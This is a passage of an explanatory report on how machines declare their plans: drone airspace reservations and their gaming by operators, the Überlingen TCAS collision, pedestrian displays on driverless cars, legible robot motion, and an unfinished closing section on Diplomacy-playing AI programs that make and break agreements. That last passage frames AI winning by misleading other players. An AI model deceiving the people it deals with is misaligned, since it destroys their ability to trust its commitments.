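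The researchers also estimated injuries on the ground, which matter more because drones carry no passengers. In their worst case, a collision scatters dangerous fragments over 72 square metres. Planning alone met a target of 1.5 injuries per 100,000 flight hours everywhere except above a dense crowd. The paper's injury figures for suburbs and cities are about half of what its own population densities imply, but correcting them does not change this result. A stricter target of 2 injuries per 10 million flight hours would require limits on stray drones even in rural areas.

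### Large volumes are easy to obey

An operator can reach the 95% target by flying accurately or by declaring a larger volume of airspace. A larger volume makes the plan more reliable but leaves less room for other aircraft. Suppose wind and navigation errors push a drone sideways with a standard deviation of 20 metres. A corridor 78 metres wide will contain it 95% of the time, and one 132 metres wide 99.9% of the time. A kilometre has room for twelve of the narrower corridors side by side, but only seven of the wider ones.

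Some operators need the extra space. In CNA's test flights in Alaska in July 2025, small drones with rotors had volumes 600 feet wide, while a fixed-wing drone needed 1,500 feet to turn. In high winds, its turns widened and it sometimes left its volume.

But an operator can also claim more space than it needs. ASTM warns that oversized volumes make the airspace less efficient, and it intends operators to use the smallest safe ones. However, the standard's only limit on overall size is a cap on the number of corners in the shapes, meant to keep the computation manageable. The standard sets no rules on fairness and only requires providers to log data that could inform such rules later. An operator could therefore keep a competitor out by booking a wide corridor for longer than necessary, or by filing flights it may never make, and its conformance record would still look excellent.

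A stricter conformance target would make this worse, because operators could meet it by declaring larger volumes. Regulators could instead measure both conformance and how much of its declared airspace each operator uses. If an operator's drones never come near the edges of their volumes, the volumes are probably too big.

Operators can also reserve less airspace by dividing their plans into smaller blocks. A drone that spends 30 minutes on a job can declare one block for the whole flight, or separate blocks for the trip out, the work and the trip back. With separate blocks, other drones can cross its outward route while it is working. In CNA's simulations with 250 flights a day, dividing such flights into three parts cut cancellations by an average of 35% when the first plan filed had priority. It also increased the number of flights that operators had to replan by 63%, partly because flights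 that would otherwise have been cancelled could go ahead at another time.

Giving priority to the first plan filed also favours operators that know their schedules early. CNA assumed that operators file parcel deliveries 30 minutes to two hours ahead but food deliveries only 15 to 30 minutes ahead, so parcel flights may have taken the best slots by the time someone orders lunch. CNA also tested an hourly lottery, in which software collects the plans for the next hour and processes them in random order within each priority level. Cancellations fell by 84%, but replanned flights rose by 86%. The lottery also moves any flight filed for the current hour to the next one, a delay that would be a problem for hot food.

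Priority levels create another incentive to make false claims. CNA's scheme, which drew on discussions around Dallas, had four levels, and operators declared the level of their own flights. A company that labelled a routine delivery as urgent would move ahead of its competitors unless someone checked the label.

Constant replanning can also make people ignore the system. On the last day of CNA's tests, pilots could schedule their own missions. The pilot with the lowest priority kept losing slots to more important flights, became frustrated, and eventually combined several deliveries into one flight that went outside the declared volumes. This is a single case, but it shows that a pilot may break a declared plan when the rules make it too hard to get a workable one accepted.

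### Traffic and obstacles that no plan covers

Sharing flight plans protects two drones from each other only if both take part, as with cars that negotiate lane changes. When 99% of drones take part, about 2% of pairs still include a drone with no declared plan, so planning can reduce collisions by a factor of 50 at most. A hundredfold reduction needs at least 99.5% participation, and a thousandfold reduction needs 99.95%. A few hobbyists who don't file plans could therefore cancel much of the benefit that ASTM estimated.

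Crewed aircraft are mostly outside the system too. An authority can mark off the airspace where a helicopter will work, and providers will pass this on to drone operators. Otherwise, F3548-21 does not cover conflicts between drones and crewed aircraft. Pérez Pan, in *Strategic deconfliction is not tactical separation*, points out that an aircraft can fly legally without appearing on a drone operator's screen, because it has no compatible transmitter or is outside sensor coverage.

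The plans of other drones also don't reveal obstacles. AOPA, an association of American pilots and aircraft owners, noted that two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane shortly after each other on 1 October 2025. Amazon had advertised the model's ability to detect and avoid obstacles. The two drones could have hit the crane even if their flight plans were compatible.

### Planning ahead or avoiding in flight

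These gaps have led to a dispute over how much to rely on planning. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about whether to keep aircraft apart by planning routes in advance or by adjusting them in flight.

Supporters of planning can point out that conflicts are easiest to solve before take-off. Delaying a drone on the ground for a minute has almost no downside, whereas a sudden turn in the air uses energy and may create another conflict. Planning also works between drones that are too far apart to detect each other, and it requires no extra sensors on a small aircraft. Pérez Pan, who thinks the industry expects too much of planning, still considers it essential for large numbers of drones.

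However, plans go out of date. According to Commercial UAV News, the FAA's approach has a second, operational layer for changes during flight, because some missions will not go as planned. Booking airspace in advance also wastes much of it, since a drone occupies only a tiny part of the booked volume at any moment. Drones that could reliably avoid each other could fly much closer together. Only avoidance in flight can deal with an aircraft that never declared a plan.

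Avoidance has its own weaknesses. Pérez Pan lists five steps from European safety guidance that all have to work: detecting the other aircraft, deciding what to do, sending the command, carrying out the manoeuvre and confirming that it worked. A delayed radio link or a slow pilot can make avoidance fail even when the sensor is excellent. An avoidance manoeuvre can also take a drone out of its declared volume and into somebody else's. If the drone's provider can't find a conflict-free update to the plan, the flight may have to become Contingent.

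The two methods work best together. Rios and colleagues describe three layers: planning, keeping aircraft apart in flight, and last-second collision avoidance. Airliners already combine air traffic control with onboard equipment that coordinates escape manoeuvres. But the layers protect against each other's failures only if they are independent. Pérez Pan warns that an operator may claim to have planning, live monitoring and traffic alerts when all three use the same data feed, so one failure disables them all.

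For flights like those around Dallas, planning may be enough to keep participating drones apart, because so few are in the air at once. The case for making drones avoid crewed aircraft in flight is much stronger, because crewed aircraft carry people and often have no declared plan in the system. Getting drones to follow their own plans more closely would not change either fact.

### The law in the United States and Europe

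In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Part 108 would govern the operators, and Part 146 would govern companies that provide them with services such as comparing flight plans and checking that drones follow them. Operators now need individual approvals or exemptions, but Rocheleau said the FAA wanted to allow flights "by rule" instead. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version of Part 108. It had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

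The most disputed part of the proposal is a rule that, as Ryan explains, would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft to give way to a drone if the aircraft does not broadcast its position. The rule would have exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. It would make sharing position a condition of having the right of way. AOPA called it a "radical departure from traffic deconfliction norms" and accused the FAA of excusing drone operators from a duty that all other operators share because the equipment is difficult or expensive. Small drones are also hard for pilots to see, which makes it difficult to give way to them. The FAA reopened the question for public comment in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance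 between drones and crewed aircraft.

The European Union's U-space regulation, Implementing Regulation 2021/664, sets rules for sharing drone flight plans. It has applied since January 2023, but only in airspace that a member state designates as U-space. Operators there must get an authorisation for each flight from a certified provider. Providers handle requests of equal priority in the order they arrive, as under F3548-21. Member states can also require conformance monitoring.

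U-space also keeps checking a plan after approving it. Pérez Pan explains that a provider may refuse to activate an authorised flight because of a higher-priority drone or a detected crewed aircraft. If a conflict appears later, the provider can alert the operator and change or withdraw the authorisation, but the operator still has to end the flight. Crewed aircraft in U-space that are not under air traffic control must continuously make their position visible to the providers. The American proposal would instead let pilots choose not to broadcast, but those who did so would lose priority over drones in some places.

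## The Überlingen collision: two machines agreed and the controller did not know

Drones around Dallas coordinate before take-off, but airliners carry equipment called TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) that coordinates in the last half-minute before a possible collision. It works without help from the ground and is a last resort when air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart.

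On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS II collision-avoidance systems collided near the German town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died. The two systems had selected compatible manoeuvres, but the controller could not see those manoeuvres and told one crew to do the opposite of what its system had instructed.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

TCAS II sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to track each aircraft's distance, bearing and closing speed, and every second it recalculates the time until closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew about the other aircraft 48 seconds before closest approach. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft would still pass too close, it issues a resolution advisory, which is a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed,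 but never to turn. A "climb" advisory calls for 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilots should respond within five seconds.

According to the FAA, two TCAS units coordinate over a data link between their transponders. If aircraft A detects the conflict first and selects a climb, it sends B a message that rules out passing above A, so B has to select a descent. When both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a fixed identification number, reverses its choice. This works like the serial-number rule for the robots at the doorway.

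The message declares a plan, but unusually, the computer that sends it does not fly the aircraft. B's descent is therefore safe only if A's pilots obey their own advisory.

### The last fifty seconds

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, radio recordings, radar and the Tupolev's TCAS memory. A Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo north to Brussels. A Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying west to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under Zurich air traffic control.

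One controller was on duty there with an assistant while his colleague rested. The controller was moving between two workstations to handle a delayed Airbus, and a faulty telephone line had taken much of his attention. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried eleven times to phone him but could not get through. To keep the aircraft properly separated, he needed to tell the Tupolev's crew by 21:33:49 to descend, but he did so a minute later.

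| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic warning | Traffic warning | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Advisory: descend | Advisory: climb. The pilot is already pushing the nose down | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:34:59 | Starting to descend | Copilot: "It says: climb". Captain: "He is guiding us down" | |
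| 21:35:03 | | Acknowledges the repeated instruction | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | Advisory: increase descent | Descending at about 1,900 feet per minute | |
| 21:35:19 | Reports "TCAS descent" by radio | Still descending | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | Still descending | Advisory: increase climb. Still descending | Radar screen updates to show the Boeing's descent |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

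The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed the machines' plan and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's. Either plan alone would have prevented the collision. The BFU cites a simulation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, in which the first two advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time their paths crossed. Even if the Tupolev had ignored both its advisory and the controller and stayed level, a Boeing descending at the normal rate would have passed roughly 600 to 700 feet below it.

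### Who knew about the plan

Each TCAS unit received the other's choice of manoeuvre, but each crew heard only its own advisory. The Tupolev's navigator said that the Boeing would pass beneath them, but the pilots kept descending. German guidance for pilots had warned that TCAS might be coordinating with another aircraft without their knowledge.

The controller knew about neither advisory. TCAS equipment could already send advisories to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated this function, so he depended on the pilots to tell him. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, as early as the busy radio channel allowed, and 13 seconds before the collision.

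The rules did not make clear which of the two instructions the Tupolev's crew should follow. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, stated that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory, but also that nothing in its procedures should prevent captains from using their best judgement. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, yet said that pilots must follow its advisories. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against collisions. It listed the response to a "climb" advisory as a recommendation, but elsewhere prohibited any manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The BFU named these incomplete and partly contradictory rules as an underlying cause of the collision.

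Training probably mattered too. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had studied the theory and trained in a parked aircraft, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS. While the Tupolev's crew were still discussing the contradiction, the controller repeated his instruction, and the investigators think this confirmed the pilots' decision to descend. He also told them the other aircraft was to their right, but it was to their left.

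### Which instruction comes first now

SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025), an article in an aviation safety encyclopedia, explains that the advisory now takes precedence over the controller's instructions. The controller should not interfere with the manoeuvre.

There are good reasons to rank TCAS above the controller in this situation. TCAS updates its calculation every second, while the radar picture in Zurich refreshed only every 12 seconds. TCAS also coordinates with the other aircraft, and a controller may not know that it has done so. An advisory often means that the controller has missed a conflict or reacted late, so a rule that favoured the controller would favour the person who had probably just made a mistake. However, the Tupolev's manual ranked terrain warnings above TCAS advisories, and American guidance allowed pilots to disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the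 flight.

Crews may disobey even a clear rule, so engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory, but it did not at Überlingen, where the aircraft descended together less than 100 feet apart in altitude. Engineers had already developed a modification, CP112, before the accident. In another EUROCONTROL simulation, it would have reversed the Boeing's advisory from descend to climb and prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew responded. A revised proposal, CP112E, followed in 2004 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). The FAA lists better reversals in such "vertical chase" situations among the improvements in version 7.1, which is now mandatory in Europe.

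This is a simple form of conformance monitoring. The Boeing's computer only has to detect that the Tupolev is descending instead of climbing, whatever the reason, and change its own plan. But the crew that obeyed its computer then has to switch from a descent to a climb within seconds.

### How often pilots follow advisories

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured compliance using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The study scored pilots' responses to 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using two methods. The strict method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, while the lenient method allowed for five seconds of reaction time and a normal rate of acceleration.

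The difference matters when an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet per minute and receives a "descend" advisory. After eight seconds, a pilot who responds exactly as expected will be descending at about 450 feet per minute, well short of the required 1,500. This response is a failure under the strict method and compliance under the lenient one.

| Method | Followed after 8 seconds | Followed after 12 seconds |
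|---|---|---|
| Strict | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Lenient | 55.0% | 53.7% |

Many of the pilots counted as non-compliant did not ignore TCAS. Under the lenient method, another 31.4% were moving in the right direction after eight seconds, but too slowly. However, compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories, the types issued at Überlingen, never exceeded 33% under either method. Under the lenient method, about 5% of responses to these advisories went the wrong way. The strict method gave a much higher count of opposite responses across all types of advisory, but the researchers suspect this count is too high. For Airbus A320-family aircraft, it was 86 out of 272, compared with one under the lenient method.

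The study also casts doubt on how well the software change would work in practice, because pilots responded incorrectly to more than half of the advisories that reversed or strengthened an earlier one. In 84% of the encounters, however, only one aircraft received an advisory, so most of the poor responses did not break a plan that two machines had coordinated.

Pilots report fewer failures. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots, who reported that 15% of advisories were not followed and 6% of responses were opposite to the advisory. Pilots who respond slowly probably remember complying, which would explain much of the gap. The most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft.

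Seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason to disregard a TCAS advisory, especially at night. The Tupolev's crew saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but the BFU concluded that neither crew could reliably judge the other's altitude or flight path by eye. The international pilots' association warns, according to FlightGlobal, that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one on the TCAS display. American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation also lists reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of scrutiny afterwards as causes of poor responses to advisories.

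One solution is to let the aircraft carry out its own advisory. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and to the guidance on the pilots' displays. If the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the system that declares the plan is much more closely linked to the system that carries it out. But some aircraft do not take part in coordination. In two weeks of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% had TCAS set to give warnings only, and 1.4% had it switched off, out of service or not installed.

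### Should controllers see the advisories?

After the collision, the BFU recommended work on "RA downlink", which sends resolution advisories to the ground automatically. The main argument for showing controllers these advisories is that pilots don't report them reliably. SKYbrary cites studies from 2009 in which pilots reported only 48% of "climb" and "descend" advisories. Many reports were also late, wrong or incomplete. A controller who doesn't know about an advisory may contradict it, as happened at Überlingen.

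From 2003 to 2007, EUROCONTROL studied whether to show controllers the collision-avoidance advisories that pilots receive. Its *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009) describes a November 2003 trial with 30 controllers from ten centres, most of whom saw clear benefits. Simulations in 2005 and 2006 gave stronger evidence than these opinions. The display improved controllers' awareness and made them less likely to instruct an aircraft that was responding to an advisory. The researchers looked for harmful effects, such as controllers concentrating too much on the advisory, and found none. SKYbrary's *Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project* reports the conclusion that the display was feasible and might improve safety, but that there was too little data to say by how much.

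The main objection to showing controllers TCAS advisories is delay. In 2003, airline pilots asked ICAO to support such displays but acknowledged that the delay in getting an advisory to the ground could be significant. If TCAS reverses an advisory, the controller may still see the old one for several seconds.

Showing the advisories on the controller's screen might have helped little at Überlingen. His first instruction ended just as the advisories began, so no display could have prevented it. The radar screen refreshed at 21:35:12 and 21:35:24, so the previous refresh was at about 21:35:00. If the advisories had appeared then, he would have had three seconds at best to notice them before repeating his instruction. Otherwise, they would have appeared at 21:35:12, nine seconds after he began to repeat the instruction and 20 seconds before the collision. He could still have withdrawn the instruction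 then, but only if he was looking at the screen.

Controllers could also misread an advisory, because it shows what TCAS has told the pilots to do, which may not be what they are doing. A display in Zurich would have shown "climb" beside a Tupolev that was descending. Given pilots' compliance rates in Europe, a controller would need to check each advisory against the aircraft's altitude, which also reaches the screen with a delay.

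Responsibility is also unclear. Under ICAO's rules, controllers are expected to keep separating aircraft until a pilot reports an advisory. A controller who sees an advisory on the screen but hears no report would still have a duty to give instructions, despite having good reason to stop. The pilot does not know whether the controller has seen it. Pilots need not report the many advisories that require no departure from the controller's instructions, but these would still appear on the screen and could distract the controller.

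Later research did not settle the matter. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller* (2014), from the European air traffic research programme, reports that simulations at Langen in Germany again showed the idea to be feasible. They were inconclusive about safety and about the best procedure, partly because they could not reproduce authentic advisories. (SKYbrary's account states that the programme ran no real-time simulations, but it also calls the research inconclusive.)

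Practice still differs between countries. By April 2015, several air traffic control organisations had decided to show advisories to controllers, while Britain's aviation regulator had asked its national provider not to. ICAO had no rules for such displays then, and the amount of detail they showed varied. SKYbrary's 2025 edition describes the displays as used by only some providers, so many controllers still depend on pilots' radio reports.

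## Driverless cars and robots that signal their intentions to people nearby

Drones and airliners exchange plans by radio, but pedestrians have no receiver for such messages. They judge an approaching car mainly by its speed and distance, and sometimes they also look at the driver. A driverless car has no driver, so carmakers and researchers have designed external displays that use lights, text, symbols or sounds to tell people outside what the car is doing. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent filed in 2013, describes several. *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) cites a survey that found at least 70 designs by mid-2019, some with smiles or googly eyes.

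### State, intention and advice

Displays can convey three different kinds of message, and only an intention is a declared plan.

| Message | Example | What the pedestrian still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| State | A turquoise lamp shows that automated driving is on | Whether the car will stop |
| Intention | A pulsing light band shows that the car is yielding | Whom it is yielding to, and whether other cars will stop |
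| Advice | The word "WALK" | Whether the advice is for them, and whether the car has checked the other lanes |

Advice is the riskiest of these because its safety depends on everyone else on the road. Even if a car yields as announced, a human driver in the next lane could hit a pedestrian who follows the car's advice to walk. De Winter and Dodou report that specialists and the international guidance of 2018 therefore recommend against telling pedestrians what to do. However, people understand "WALK" and "DON'T WALK" quickly, whereas they have to learn what an abstract light means. But some text is ambiguous. "GO" on the front of a car could mean that the pedestrian should go or that the car is about to.

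Early designs varied widely. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) describes robotaxis in Dallas with English text on their sides, and Ford test cars with a blinking screen above the windscreen. Other designers projected messages onto the road, which can show where a car will go as well as whether it will stop. Regulators have been slow to accept even simple projections. In April 2026, the UN working party on vehicle lighting postponed a decision on projected turn signals, noting concerns from representatives of vulnerable road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules.

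### Do displays help people cross?

De Winter and Dodou describe a 2019 virtual-reality experiment by de Clercq and co-authors, in which 28 people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. The experiment tested four displays, including a front brake light and the word "WALK". The car began to brake 35 metres away, and its display switched from "not yielding" to "yielding" at 50, 35 or 20 metres. Participants felt safe sooner with any of the four displays than with none. The benefit was largest at 50 metres, when the display changed before the car began to brake. When ranking the five options, 23 of the 28 participants put the car with no display last.

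Pressing a button is much less risky than stepping into a road, and the participants had only one car to watch. On real streets, people seem to manage without displays. For *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Moore, Currano and colleagues sent a car that only appeared to be driverless into everyday traffic with no display. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing unusual, but all crossed in front of it. The researchers concluded that a car's motion may be enough in routine encounters. They did not test a display for comparison, so we can't know from this study whether one would have saved the pedestrians time.

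Field trials with displays give mixed results, and people seem to like the displays more than they use them. De Winter and Dodou cite a 2019 trial on busy city streets in which pedestrians often failed to notice a light strip, though most said afterwards that they liked the idea. In a 2021 trial with an automated shuttle, 17 of 30 people called its external signals necessary, 8 helpful but unnecessary, and 5 unnecessary. Only 16 of the 30 said the display made the shuttle easier to understand or predict.

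### When the display is wrong

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when people notice a false display. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each attempted 50 crossings of a one-lane virtual road, walking freely in a room-sized simulator. Each time, a car came round a bend at 48 km/h. In the first 36 crossings the car yielded 24 times, and in 18 of these a bright white band around it pulsed to signal this. During those 36 crossings, the band never lit up when the car was not going to stop.

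On the 37th crossing, the band lit up when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed. It reached the pedestrian 2.8 seconds later. By then 35% of participants had walked onto the road, and the car hit some of them. Others had started to cross but stepped back in time. The same people had almost never been on the road when a car without a lit band drove past, so the light was very probably the cause. (The 35% leaves out seven people who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that weren't stopping.)

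Half the participants had learned to expect the light one second before the car braked, and the other half one second after. The two groups did about equally badly at the first failure, although the researchers had expected the early light to encourage more blind trust. At the second failure, on the last crossing, nobody used to the early light was misled again, but some of those used to the late light were. The researchers suspect that the early-light group had learned to wait and check that the car was slowing. The late light left little time for that, so people had less chance to form the habit.

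Participants had trusted the display too much, even given the evidence they had. A display that is wrong up to 15% of the time could plausibly give eighteen correct signals in a row. But the researchers had also told them what the light meant, and most people don't question whether a signal on a car is accurate.

The simulator had no sound and nobody could get hurt, so the 35% is not an estimate for real streets. The researchers had also made the band brighter because people in pilot tests sometimes missed it. A display on a real street must be conspicuous to be useful, but that also makes it more likely to mislead people when it fails.

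A display can mislead in this way even when it works correctly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give the example of a car signaling that it is yielding to someone further down the road. The message is accurate, but a nearer pedestrian thinks it is meant for them and steps out.

### What cars show now

Waymo's robotaxis display messages on a lit dome on the roof. TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two that the company introduced in 2023. Moving grey and white rectangles mean the car is yielding to pedestrians, and a yellow figure means somebody is crossing. The second message helps drivers behind, who may not be able to see why the Waymo has stopped. Waymo also warns cyclists when a passenger may be about to open a door.

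These signals help only if the car yields. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* summarises a column by the journalist Fowler, who in one week recorded more than a dozen Waymos that did not stop while he was using a crosswalk. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. The company reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, but that figure covers the whole driving system and does not measure the dome's effect.

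Regulators have focused on marker lamps, which signal only that automated driving is on. Mercedes-Benz builds turquoise ones into the front lights, rear lights and mirrors of cars with its Drive Pilot system. The company says they also help police see whether the person behind the wheel is allowed to do something other than drive. According to the car news site WapCar, California gave Mercedes-Benz a two-year testing permit for the lamps, and Nevada allowed them on model year 2026 production cars.

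UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules for marker lamps are still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a version that would put the lamps at the front and rear of cars. They would switch on automatically where national law requires them and stay off where it prohibits them. Japan wanted to finish the text without delay in October, but the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the colour turquoise. A separate proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would forbid flashing, so the lamps could not also signal that the car is yielding.

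In November 2026, China submitted a survey of 4,865 people to the UN task force. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, 83.6% supported marker lamps, but 72.3% of pedestrians said they hesitated on seeing an automated vehicle and 78.1% of cyclists said they would slow down. People may behave differently in traffic than they say in a questionnaire, but these answers suggest that a lamp showing only the car's state could make people wait longer, whereas "yielding" displays shortened the wait in experiments.

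A light meant to show that a car is driving itself can also lose its meaning if other cars use it. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith reports in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves* that he found turquoise lights on several new cars in a Chinese shopping mall. These cars had only driver assistance, so a person still had to watch the road. If such lights become common, a police officer who sees a driver asleep in a car with turquoise lights will not know whether the car is driving itself. Smith wants regulators to look out for the colour on new, imported and modified vehicles.

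### Motion that shows the goal

A robot can also signal its intentions through the way it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa proposed a measure of this in 2013 and distinguished legible motion from predictable motion. Motion is legible if an observer who does not know the robot's goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, which usually means an efficient path.

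Their measure starts with a model of the observer, who assumes that the robot dislikes detours. Suppose the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q. The probability that it is heading for goal G is proportional to

P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + V(Q→G) − V(S→G)]).

P(G) is the observer's initial belief, C is the cost of the path so far, and V is the lowest possible cost between two points. The term in brackets is the extra cost the robot would incur if G were its goal. Dividing each goal's value by the sum of the values for all the goals gives probabilities.

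The legibility of a path is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, weighted towards the beginning:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt,

where both integrals run from 0 to T, the end of the movement. An early correct inference counts for most because it leaves the person time to react. The robot looks for a path with a high score, minus a penalty for the path's cost.

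Take a robot hand that starts 40 centimetres from the edge of a shelf. Two cups stand on the edge, 10 centimetres to the left and right of the point straight ahead, and the robot wants the right-hand one. Let each extra centimetre of travel count for 0.5 in the exponent. Both cups are equally far from the start and equally likely at first, so the formula reduces to

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × (distance to left cup − distance to right cup))).

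The most efficient path is a straight line of 41.2 centimetres. On a more legible path, the hand first moves diagonally, 10 centimetres forward and 10 to the right, until it is directly in front of the right-hand cup, and then moves straight ahead. This path is 44.1 centimetres long.

| Distance travelled | P(right), straight path | P(right), legible path |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 58% | 72% |
| 10 cm | 68% | 88% |
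| 20 cm | 89% | 97% |
| 30 cm | 99% | 99% |
| Legibility score | 0.74 | 0.86 |

A 7% longer path lets the observer reach 90% confidence about the robot's goal after about 11 centimetres instead of 21. A wider swing to the right would score even higher, because the formula considers only two goals. But a real observer might wonder whether the robot was reaching for something else, which is one reason to penalise long paths.

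Experiments with people support having robots signal their intentions. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) describes an earlier study in which people and a robot worked together more fluidly when its motion was legible than when it was only predictable. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion made people feel safer and trust the robot more.

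### Braking compared with a lit sign

A car can make its motion easier to interpret by braking earlier than it needs to. This takes extra time, but the braking is also part of yielding. In Kaleefathullah and colleagues' simulator, the gentler stop from 48 km/h took six seconds and 40 metres, a distance the car would have covered in three seconds without braking. A car that stops only to appear to yield has still yielded. Even if it brakes for only one second and then changes its plan, it is travelling 8 km/h slower and the pedestrian has slightly more time.

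A car can light a sign without effort or any change in speed, so the sign is cheap talk in the sense of the stag hunt. A company has little reason to make its cars signal falsely that they will yield, because they might hit someone. A company that wants faster trips has more reason to make them signal falsely that they won't yield, since pedestrians would then wait. Most of the research concerns false signals that a car will yield, which are more dangerous.

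The advantage of a sign is that it can announce a stop before braking begins, or explain an ambiguous slow approach. Motion is easy to misread. De Winter and Dodou cite a study of 56 crashes at European junctions in which 36 of the pedestrians and cyclists had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. Unusual movements are not much clearer. When 1,104 people watched animations of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to show that it would stop, the effect was small and few understood the movement.

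A cautious design would light the sign only once the brakes are on, as an ordinary brake light does. The sign would then show something the car is already doing, but pedestrians would lose most of the time they gain from an earlier signal. With the earlier signal, a pedestrian has a second or two to check by eye that the car is slowing. A manufacturer that wants to use it could log when the sign lit up and when the car slowed, so that an inspector could count how often the car failed to slow after signaling.

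### Several people and several cars

Most experiments have tested one pedestrian and one car. On a real street, two people may read the same "yielding" sign when the car has detected only one of them. A pedestrian on a wide road may see one car signal that it is yielding while another, in the next lane, shows nothing. The second car may not be yielding, or it may not have a display. De Winter and Dodou found no research on people who receive signals from several automated cars at once. More recently, *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) used eye tracking to study how displays interfere with crossing on multi-lane streets, and *eHMI for All* (2026) included cyclists and drivers as well as pedestrians.

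One possible remedy is to address each person separately, for instance through augmented-reality glasses, but this would exclude anyone without the device. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has instead worked on sounds that the car can aim at an individual, according to Axios' *Seeking a common language for self-driving cars* (2021). These could also reach blind people, who can't use a light signal and find it hard to detect a quiet electric car's braking. Young children and visitors who don't read the language would have similar trouble with text.

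How legible a motion is also depends on where the observer is. Someone standing behind the robot can easily see the curve towards the right-hand cup, but someone at the side of the table can barely see it because the sideways movement is along their line of sight. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a version of the measure that first projects the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view. With people on two sides of the table, the robot has to favour one view or accept a path that is less clear to both.

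## Diplomacy programs that make agreements and break them

Unlike a robotaxi company, which gains little by misleading pedestrians, a player of the board game Diplomacy can win by misleading the other players. Seven players each control a country on a map of Europe, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 marked territories, called supply centres, wins. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deceptive proposals in the game, explains that in each turn the players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at the same moment. All units are equally strong, so an army can dislodge another only with support from a second unit, which often belongs to another player. Players therefore need each other's help, but no rule makes them keep a promise.

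### Two ways to agree on a move

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes research at the AI company DeepMind. The researchers started with programs that played Diplomacy without messages. These programs had learned from human games and then improved through trial and error. One neural network suggested moves, and another estimated each player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers then let the programs make contracts, each of which restricts what two players may do in the next turn.

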